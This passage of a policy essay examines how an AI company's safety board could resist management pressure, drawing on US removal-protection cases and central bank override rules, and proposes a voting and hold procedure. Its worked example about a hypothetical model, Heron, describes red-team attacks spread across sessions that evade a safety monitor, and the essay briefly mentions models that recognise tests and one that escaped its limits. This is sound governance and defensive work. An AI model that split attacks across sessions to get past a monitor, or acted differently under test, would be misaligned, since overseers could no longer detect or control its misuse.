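US law has long tried to protect the members of independent agencies from this sort of pressure. Members serve for a fixed number of years, so a new president can't just install a new commission. Their terms end at different times, which spreads the appointments across several presidencies. In many agencies, the law has also allowed the president to remove a member only for cause, usually defined as "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which does not include disagreement with the member's vote.

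In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. He didn't accuse them of any of these failings. Their dismissal letters described their service as "inconsistent with my administration's priorities", according to NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

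Slaughter sued and lost. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that protecting FTC commissioners from being fired without cause was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had allowed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so anyone who uses that power must answer to the president, who can fire them at will. The Court considered the FTC's powers to write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies to be executive.

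The decision concerned only the FTC, but dozens of agencies have similar limits on removing their members. The Congressional Research Service thinks the president can now probably dismiss those members at will too. They include members of several bodies that seem like good examples for a safety board to follow, such as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission. Trump had already dismissed a member of another, Christopher Hanson of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in June 2025. These bodies' procedures for handling dissent may still work, but members who use them have lost much of their protection from dismissal.

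The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook over allegations, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that she could stay while her lawsuit continues. The majority upheld the Fed's protection because it saw the Fed as the successor to national banks that early Congresses had deliberately kept at a distance from politicians. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

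The majority held that before a governor can be fired, they must receive an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also required a "substantial threshold" for cause, which depends partly on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the job. It did not decide whether the allegations justify firing Cook.

Trump tried again in October, when he set up a "committee of inquiry" to hear the allegations against Cook, as PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026) reported. Its three members are his top economic adviser, his choice for labor secretary and his appointee as head of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In early November the two sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). The administration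 has scheduled the hearing for 14 December. Cook, who remains a governor for now, has declined to attend, and her lawyer called the committee "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", as ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reported.

Whether or not the allegations are true, a right to reply is worth much less if the person who wants to remove a member also picks who hears the reply.

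### Do members vote differently when they can lose their seats?

The Supreme Court reasoned in *Cook* that without real limits on removal, any misstep could become a pretext for firing a Federal Reserve governor, and that governors who knew this would speak and vote more cautiously. The Court offered this as common sense and had no data on how governors vote when they fear for their jobs.

Researchers have come closer by studying judges and company directors.

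In 2009 the legal scholar Joanna Shepherd found that judges on American state supreme courts were more likely to vote for the government's side if they needed the governor or legislature to keep them in office. The effect disappeared among judges who had permanent tenure or were in their last term before compulsory retirement. Carlos Berdejó and Noam Yuchtman found a related pattern in Washington State, where elected trial judges gave sentences about 10% longer for serious crimes at the end of their electoral cycle than at the start.

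Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna studied independent directors of Chinese companies, whose dissents are public. Directors were more likely to dissent once the chair who had appointed them had left. Dissents also clustered in the 60 days before the director or the chair left, when the director had less to lose.

These studies don't prove that an AI board would behave the same way. Judges who want a longer career may differ from those who don't in ways a study can't fully capture, and a Chinese director may wait until the end to dissent because the company's problems are obvious by then. Still, the three studies reach similar conclusions about very different jobs. All three concern people who might not be kept on, which is a milder threat than dismissal, so a rule against firing members would do little if they need management's approval for a second term.

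People can also resist the pressure. Cook voted for higher interest rates in October while a president who wanted lower ones was trying to remove her. But she had a Supreme Court ruling in her favor, so her vote may be better evidence that protection works than that people don't need it.

### Who can remove a member of an AI safety board?

OpenAI's public agreements offer committee members little protection against removal. Not For Private Gain's point-by-point list of OpenAI's commitments to California and Delaware includes no fixed term for members and no requirement to give a reason for removing one. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general about a material change to the committee's authority, but replacing its members would not change its authority. OpenAI's unpublished documents may contain stronger terms.

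Managers formally can't remove committee members, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, which also appoints and removes the directors of the business. But most of the same people sit on both boards. A committee member who also sits on the business's board will hear there that a launch must happen this quarter, then have to set that aside when the committee meets, and will have to keep working with colleagues who wanted the launch. The overlap helps because these members learn about planned products early and understand what a delay would involve. But someone who sits only on the nonprofit's board has fewer relationships to protect.

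A company that wants its board to be free to disagree with it could give each member a single term of perhaps four years, with no reappointment, and stagger the terms. It could list the grounds for removal in advance, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or repeatedly missing meetings. The member would see the evidence and have time to respond, and people with no stake in a pending release would decide whether to remove them. AI changes quickly, so a member's knowledge would sometimes go out of date before the term ended. The company could add expert advisers to help with this, which would weaken the board's independence less than making members easy to remove.

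Voting rules can protect a board even if its members have no protection from dismissal. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond to *Slaughter* by requiring a quorum or a supermajority. The same approach suits a safety board that holds a model by default. If a five-member board needs four members present to approve a release, dismissing two of them blocks every release until the company appoints a replacement. The company could quickly appoint friendlier people, so new members should vote only on models whose safety tests began after they joined.

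### The case for letting someone overrule the board

There is also a serious argument against protecting board members from removal, which is that voters have nobody to punish if a protected board makes terrible decisions. In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the president must be able to remove officials so that they answer to the president, who answers to the public, according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*.

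The argument is weaker for a company, because the public doesn't elect its chief executive. But a safety board that nobody can correct is also a problem. Its members may be part-time and may misread a technical report that staff understand well. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it, which is especially dangerous if the board can only check the work superficially.

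The effect of an override depends on its form, as a calculation shows. Suppose a board of five needs three votes to decide, and each member is right 80% of the time. A manager who is also right 80% of the time, and judges independently, can override a hold whenever they think the model is safe.

| When the manager can override a hold | Unsafe models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 5.8% | 5.8% |
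| Only if the board voted 3–2 to hold | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| Always | 24.6% | 1.2% |

An unlimited override more than quadruples wrongful releases. It prevents barely more wrongful holds than an override limited to close votes, because a board rarely votes 4–1 or 5–0 to hold a safe model.

If 10% of models are unsafe, the limited override is worth having when a wrongful release is less than nine times as bad as a wrongful hold. With the invented figures used earlier, a wrongful release was about eight times as bad as a wrongful three-month hold and 50 times as bad as a wrongful two-week hold, so the override would be worth having only for the longer hold. There is therefore a reasonable case for letting someone review a long hold that passed by a single vote.

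The manager in this example has no bias. A bonus or a launch date could bias a real manager toward release, which would raise the share of unsafe models released. A real manager may also know more than the board. If the manager were right 95% of the time, an unlimited override would release 10.5% of unsafe models and hold only 0.3% of safe ones. But a manager who knows that much more should be able to tell the board what it is missing, and the board could then change its decision.

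### How governments overrule central banks

Several democracies let the government overrule its central bank, but make it do so in public. Canada's rule came out of a crisis in 1961, when the government wanted looser monetary policy than the Bank of Canada's governor, James Coyne, and tried to remove him with a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, and Coyne then resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government would accept final responsibility for monetary policy. Since 1967 the finance minister has been able to direct the bank, but only through specific written instructions that cover a fixed period, and the minister must publish them.

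Britain's Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy in "extreme economic circumstances". An order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. In Australia, the government can overrule the central bank if it sends Parliament its reasons along with the bank's.

No government has ever used any of these powers. That could mean that having to explain an override deters poorly justified ones, or that ministers get what they want in private. The rules still settle who is responsible. If a Canadian minister thinks the central bank is badly wrong, the law lets the minister say so without removing the governor.

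### Making it harder to ignore the board

A company can prevent many bypasses by listing the decisions that managers must bring to the board. Each line below addresses a case in which a board had no role, was brought in late or had an uncertain role.

| Managers must come to the board before they... | Case |
|---|---|
| let anyone outside the company use a new model, even in a small test or through a partner | GPT-4 in India |
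| decide that a model needs no review | Murati's dispute with Altman |
| continue or restart tests after a model has escaped its limits | Hugging Face |
| release a held model for a reason the board hasn't considered | Aducanumab |
| announce a new version of a plan the board opposed | Axon |

The list has to be enforced somehow. The engineers who switch on access to a model could require a reference number from the board's secretary before they do so, much as a pharmacist requires a prescription. In an emergency, such as an urgent security fix, they could act first and tell the board within a day.

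Anyone who overrides the board should sign a statement that identifies which of its findings they reject, gives their evidence, and sets a date when the override ends unless somebody renews it. Michael Griffin could easily have met these requirements when he approved *Discovery*'s launch in 2006, because he knew his experts' objections and had reasons for accepting the risk. A manager who simply wanted to launch on time would find it harder. Managers should never need an override to delay a model the board has approved, because the board's approval permits a release but doesn't require one.

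At OpenAI, it isn't clear who could properly sign an override of the safety committee's hold on a release. Managers shouldn't be able to, because the committee exists to check them. That leaves the Foundation's full board. But the only two directors known to sit on that board and not on the business's board, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are both members of the committee. Any majority that overruled the committee would therefore consist mainly or entirely of people who also direct the business.

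This makes notice to an outside authority more important. The agreements already require the nonprofit to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or of the business's mission. OpenAI could also give the attorneys general notice, perhaps five working days, before it releases a model against the committee's decision, and send them the signed reasons and the committee's reply. It could notify them the day a committee member resigns or loses their seat, and let the member attach a letter. State lawyers may not be able to judge a dispute about a hacking model on their own, but the California agreement lets the attorney general hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

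## What would a complete procedure look like in a contested release?

A regulator can judge an override properly only if it can see how the safety board reached its decision. No AI company is known to have published a full procedure for a divided board, but laws and earlier proposals contain some of the parts.

### What laws and earlier proposals already cover

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to a legal standard for release decisions. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, they also get less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories promise to release a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed something or the safeguards fail.

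A company that signs also sends the AI Office a report on each model. The report has to explain how the company decided to go ahead, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what foreseeable conditions would undermine its reasons. The company can't redact the report unless national security law requires it. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report every six months. A safety board's votes and dissents would fit well in this report.

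California's frontier AI act (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. Neither the act nor the EU code sets a voting rule. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the framework it wrote for this law. A company could therefore make its board's voting rule enforceable by including it in the framework, though the threat of penalties is also a reason to leave it out. The company could instead put the rule in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's certificate already contains its rule that only the mission counts on safety issues.

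*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a set of decision rules, although for a project run by the US government. A board of technical experts would decide reversible matters by simple majority and need a supermajority for decisions that might be irreversible. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

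*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies record each important decision before acting on it. A supervisor would read the full record, including the names of people who challenged the decision, and the public would get a summary without those names. Schuett and colleagues describe a possible rule that would let a company's directors override a board's decision only by the same majority that the board had.

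Company policies are less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, 75% for its rules on whether to go ahead with a model but 0% for naming who is responsible for each risk. The paper also quotes G42's description of its governance board, which has four members and so could split evenly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) lists deployment decisions among the field's unsolved problems and deliberately leaves the solutions to others. A company can start from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a public-domain draft based mainly on the EU code, and add a procedure for its board.

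### A proposed procedure

The procedure below is a new proposal. Most of its steps have some support from other institutions, but nobody has tried the combination.

| Step | What supports it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a standing interpretation of the mandate when no release is pending | The Fed has had one since 2012, though its 2020 text may have delayed rate rises | Fair |
| Write the questions before test results arrive, then collect sealed estimates | The wording of questions at FDA panels, and experiments with anonymous estimates | Fair |
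| Discuss facts that only one member knows, and let the chair speak last | Many experiments show that groups overlook such facts, but few test this remedy | Weak for the remedy |
| Vote simultaneously on each question and on release, and let the release vote decide | The FDA's change in 2007, and a proof that separate majorities can conflict | Fairly good |
| Require four of five votes to release, and let two members impose a 14-day hold if they name the evidence they need | Calculations with invented figures | Weak |
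| Require a majority to extend the hold | The same calculations | Weak |
| Record reasons and dissents, redacted for the public and complete for a regulator | Research on the Fed's transcripts, and the NRC's published votes | Fair |
| Score the decision six months later | General reasoning | Weak |

If four of the five board members support release on the first ballot, the company can release the model. If only three do, the other two can hold it for 14 days, but they must name evidence that staff can gather in that time and that would change their votes. If they can't, the company can release the model immediately, and the board records their dissent. Extending the hold takes three votes, so two members can't block a release indefinitely.

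If three or more members oppose release on the first ballot, the model stays unreleased until the company returns with new evidence or a safer plan. Publishing model weights always takes four votes, even after a hold.

The 14-day limit comes from the invented figures used earlier for the harm from delays and wrongful releases. If the extra test is right 80% of the time, a hold longer than about 16 days does more harm than it prevents.

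### A disputed release, day by day

Suppose a company wants to release Heron, a hypothetical model that is good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Heron runs on the company's own computers, where a monitor looks for attacks and cuts them off. The board has five members: a chair, an economist, a lawyer, an engineer and a security chief who used to run a hospital's computer systems. Under their standing interpretation, adopted in January, a release may add no more than a 1% risk of severe harm in its first year, and the company must show that the release is within this limit.

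On **Day 1**, a Monday, the board receives the final Safeguards Report. Before testing began, the board agreed to ask whether the safeguards stop people from using Heron for attacks and whether they stop Heron from acting without permission.

**Day 4.** An employee sends the board's secretary a two-page objection. Staff tested the monitor on one session at a time, so nobody knows whether it would detect an attack spread across many sessions.

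**On day 10,** each member gives the secretary a sealed sheet with an estimate of the risk and one fact colleagues may not know. The security chief writes that the criminals who once broke into her hospital's network spread their work over 19 days.

**Day 12.** The board meets and discusses those facts before it opens the estimates. The employee knew about the untested weakness and the security chief knew that real attackers might exploit it, but neither knew both facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose everyone agrees that the risk of severe harm is 5% if the monitor has this weakness and 0.4% if it doesn't, but disagrees about how likely the weakness is.

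| Member | Chance of a gap, before discussion | Chance of a gap, after discussion | Risk of severe harm | Risk if a new test passes | Risk if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 5% | 5% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Economist | 2% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| Lawyer | 5% | 10% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Engineer | 35% | 35% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Security chief | 10% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.8% | 3.0% |

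The security chief's first estimate implied a risk of just under 0.9%, so four members would have voted to release Heron before the discussion. Now her estimate and the engineer's are above the limit. The lawyer, assigned to answer the employee, writes that the objection changed two members' estimates and one likely vote.

The members vote at the same time on paper slips. All five think Heron won't act without permission, but only three think the safeguards stop misuse, and the same three vote for release. The engineer and the security chief ask for a hold. They want outside testers to try 40 attacks spread over several sessions, and would vote for release if no more than one got past the monitor. Everyone expects such a test to be right about 80% of the time and writes down what their estimate would be after each result, shown in the last two columns. Both objectors' estimates would fall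 below 1% if the monitor passed, so the test could change their votes and the hold is valid.

**Day 15.** The testers get access, and the 14 days begin.

**Day 26.** Seven of the 40 attacks have got past the monitor.

**Day 29.** Four members now put the risk of a general release above 1%. Staff suggest releasing Heron only to organisations whose identity they have checked, while they build a monitor that compares a customer's sessions. Everyone thinks this would lower the risk to about 0.4%. The board votes on the options in pairs, and the limited release beats a general release by four votes to one and a further hold by five to none. The economist votes for the limited release but records her disagreement with the restriction.

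The company releases Heron that day, and the board publishes a short statement:

> The board approved Heron for verified organisations by five votes to none. At our first meeting, three members supported a general release and two asked for a further test. In that test, seven of 40 attempts at misuse succeeded. Four members concluded that a general release would exceed our risk limit. One disagreed, because she thought few criminals could carry out such attacks. We will reconsider a general release once a new monitor has passed the same test.

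The statement doesn't mention attacks spread over several sessions, since that would tell criminals what to try. The regulator receives the complete signed opinions on the same day. The public gets the names and the withheld details when the new monitor works or after a year, whichever comes first.

Six months later, the board reviews its decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging a decision by how people made it rather than how it turned out. For Heron, reviewers would check whether the members had seen the evidence, stated their uncertainty and answered the employee in writing, and whether the employee had suffered for objecting. Judging only by results would encourage a board to hold back every model, much as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients.

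The board can also score its members' estimates with the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. It is the squared difference between a forecast and what happened, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. The gap turned out to be real, so the engineer scores (1 − 0.35)², or about 0.42, and the economist scores 0.96. The board can learn very little from one result about who judges risk well, but if members made five checkable forecasts for each of ten models a year, it would have 50 results to learn from.

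### The same release under two other designs

Now suppose the board works by consensus and keeps its record private. On Day 12 the chair asks whether anyone objects, and the engineer does. The others point out that customers are waiting and that staff can watch Heron closely after launch. The outcome then depends largely on how stubborn the engineer is. If the engineer gives way, the company releases Heron that day with the gap in its monitor, and outsiders hear only that the board approved it. If not, the company has to wait, perhaps for months, because nobody has said what evidence would be enough.

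Under a simple majority with immediate named dissents, the company also releases Heron on Day 12, by three votes to two. Hospitals learn at once that two members were worried, and some delay using it. But the engineer has to leave out the most useful part of the warning because criminals would read it too. The security chief only just changed her mind, and she may not want her name attached to a losing vote. If she votes with the majority, the public sees a four-to-one vote and thinks only the engineer was worried.

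The invented case favors the proposal because the extra test found a real danger, which it usually wouldn't. The following table therefore compares the designs over many models, assuming that each member and the extra test are right 80% of the time. In the row on pressure, members who doubt that a model is safe still vote to release it one time in five.

| | Proposal | Consensus, private record | Simple majority, named dissents |
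|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe models released | 1.7% | 0.03% to 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Safe models held after the final vote | 9.9% | 5.8% to 67% | 5.8% |
| Unsafe models released under pressure | 9.8% | 0.6% to 25% | 25% |
| Extra delay for Heron | 17 days | None, or no fixed limit | None |
| Who learns about the split at once? | The public, without names, and a regulator | Nobody outside | Everyone |

Consensus can work like anything from a unanimity rule, if every objector stands firm, to a simple majority, if the smaller side always gives way. An outsider who sees only unanimous decisions can't tell how the board is reaching them.

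Pressure on board members leads to many more unsafe releases under every design. The proposal still releases fewer unsafe models than a simple majority because two members who resist can get a test, but its rate of unsafe releases rises almost sixfold. The rules for removing and reappointing members therefore matter at least as much as the voting rule.

Named dissents make members accountable soonest and probably encourage them to prepare. But they also discourage candour, since the Fed's newcomers argued less once they knew the public would read their words. The proposal protects the discussion and the sealed estimates, but members will still know their names become public within a year. A private consensus lets members speak most freely, although experts who want to look competent may still prefer to appear united.

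The proposal doesn't clearly beat a simple majority on cost. If 10% of models are unsafe, the earlier invented figures imply that the extra test saves about $41 million per model reviewed, while the 17-day delays cost about $45 million, even before counting safe models that fail the test by mistake. But if members recognise 90% of safe models and only 60% of unsafe ones, the saving rises to about $184 million and the cost of delay falls to about $16 million. The case for the proposal depends on boards missing real dangers more often than they see dangers that aren't there. That seems likely for models that can recognise tests, but nobody has measured it. For a minor update to a model already in use, a simple majority is probably good enough.

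### Where the comparison with central banks breaks down

A safety board gets much less feedback on its decisions than a central bank. If each release carried a 5% risk of severe harm and the board believed the figure was 1%, it would need 59 releases to have a 95% chance of seeing severe harm at least once. At ten releases a year, that would take about six years. One case would still be only weak evidence that the board's estimate was too low, because even at a true risk of 1%, the board would see at least one in 59 releases about 45% of the time.

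A board can learn faster from near misses, such as successful attempts to get past a safeguard, because they happen more often than disasters. But this works only if near misses and disasters have the same causes. Some harms, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, may take years to appear, so the board should repeat its six-month review after a year or two.

Some of a safety board's decisions are also final. A Fed member who loses a vote may win the same argument six weeks later, but once a model's weights are published, a board member who voted against publishing them can't get the decision reversed.

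Whether a release can be reversed matters more for some steps than others. Sealed estimates, simultaneous votes and early discussion of unshared facts all improve a decision before anyone acts on it, so they should be useful either way. Published dissents partly rely on a later chance to change course. When a release is irreversible, as with published weights, a minority's power to delay it becomes the most important part of the proposal. That power also has the least evidence behind it, because no central bank studied here gives it to a minority of its committee.

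A safety board also gets most of its test results from the company whose model it is judging, whereas a central bank gets its inflation figures from government statisticians and can't choose which prices they count. Drug and nuclear regulators have the same problem as the board, so they are a better guide to handling evidence. They can send inspectors and demand more data, and they have large scientific staffs. A part-time board has none of this unless its company or an outside evaluator provides it.

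### Could companies live with this procedure?

Managers would probably object first that the procedure is too slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, 75 days after the company released GPT-6 Astra. Heron's 29-day review would take up more than a third of that time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented two new models at once, so a board may also have to review several together. A few weeks' delay can also matter commercially. OpenAI said at launch that GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*), and such a lead may not last long.

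But most reviews would be shorter than Heron's. If 10% of models are unsafe and members are right 80% of the time, the board votes three to two for release in about 19% of cases, so the 17-day delays add an average of about three days per release. The company can do much of its launch preparation during the first 12 days, and the board can keep the full procedure for models that reach or approach a capability threshold. OpenAI has accepted a longer wait than Heron's, since the system card for GPT-6.2 appeared 50 days after the company announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra.

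A company could still shorten its reviews gradually until they meant little. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long a company takes to build a system next to how long it takes to check it, which would let outsiders see whether the time for checking was shrinking.

Leaks are harder to prevent. News that two members want to hold a model could move share prices or help a rival, and someone on the losing side might be tempted to tell a journalist. Promising to publish dissents may reduce that temptation, since the member's objections will become public anyway. Only the secretary needs to keep the sealed sheets. The regulator's copy might also have to be disclosed under public records law. The California Legislature exempted reports of safety incidents, assessments of risk from internal use and employees' warnings from the state's law, but a board's dissent isn't clearly any of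 these. The company and the regulator should settle how to handle this before the first dissent arrives.

Two members could also abuse the hold, perhaps because they oppose the company's strategy or want to embarrass its managers. They can use it only once per model, and only if the test result could change their votes, but they could still invent a test that sounds reasonable and lie about what would change their minds. Publishing the number of holds that changed a decision would make this easier to spot. If a pair of members asked for ten holds and none of the tests found anything, their colleagues would have good reason to question their judgment. An outside evaluator should decide whether staff can do the test in 14 days, because a hostile majority could otherwise reject every request.

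Companies can also time holds tactically. OpenAI announced its delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). No public evidence shows that the meeting affected the decision. But if a company published the test a model must pass and the result that would end the hold, it would be easier to tell whether the hold was for safety or for show.

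The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may have no such board. If a careful company waits and a careless one releases a similar model, the public faces much the same danger and the careful company loses customers. The leaders of several large AI companies said in September that progress was too fast, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that none of them can slow the others down by acting alone. A single company's procedure can't fix that, but it can make the company's own model safer, and the company can warn the makers of similar models by publishing its test results.

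A standing interpretation, sealed estimates and simultaneous votes barely affect a company's competitive position, because they don't delay a release or reveal what a model can do. A company could start with those and add the hold later. Rosenbacke and colleagues looked at fifty older ways of controlling powerful people and organisations, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

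The hold would be easier to accept if the law applied something like it to everyone. The two leading US companies have proposed different versions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains that OpenAI's proposal wouldn't let the evaluator block a release, whereas Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under Anthropic's version, a careful company would have less to fear from less careful rivals. But the government would face the same disagreements about evidence and acceptable risk, and it would also need a procedure for settling them.
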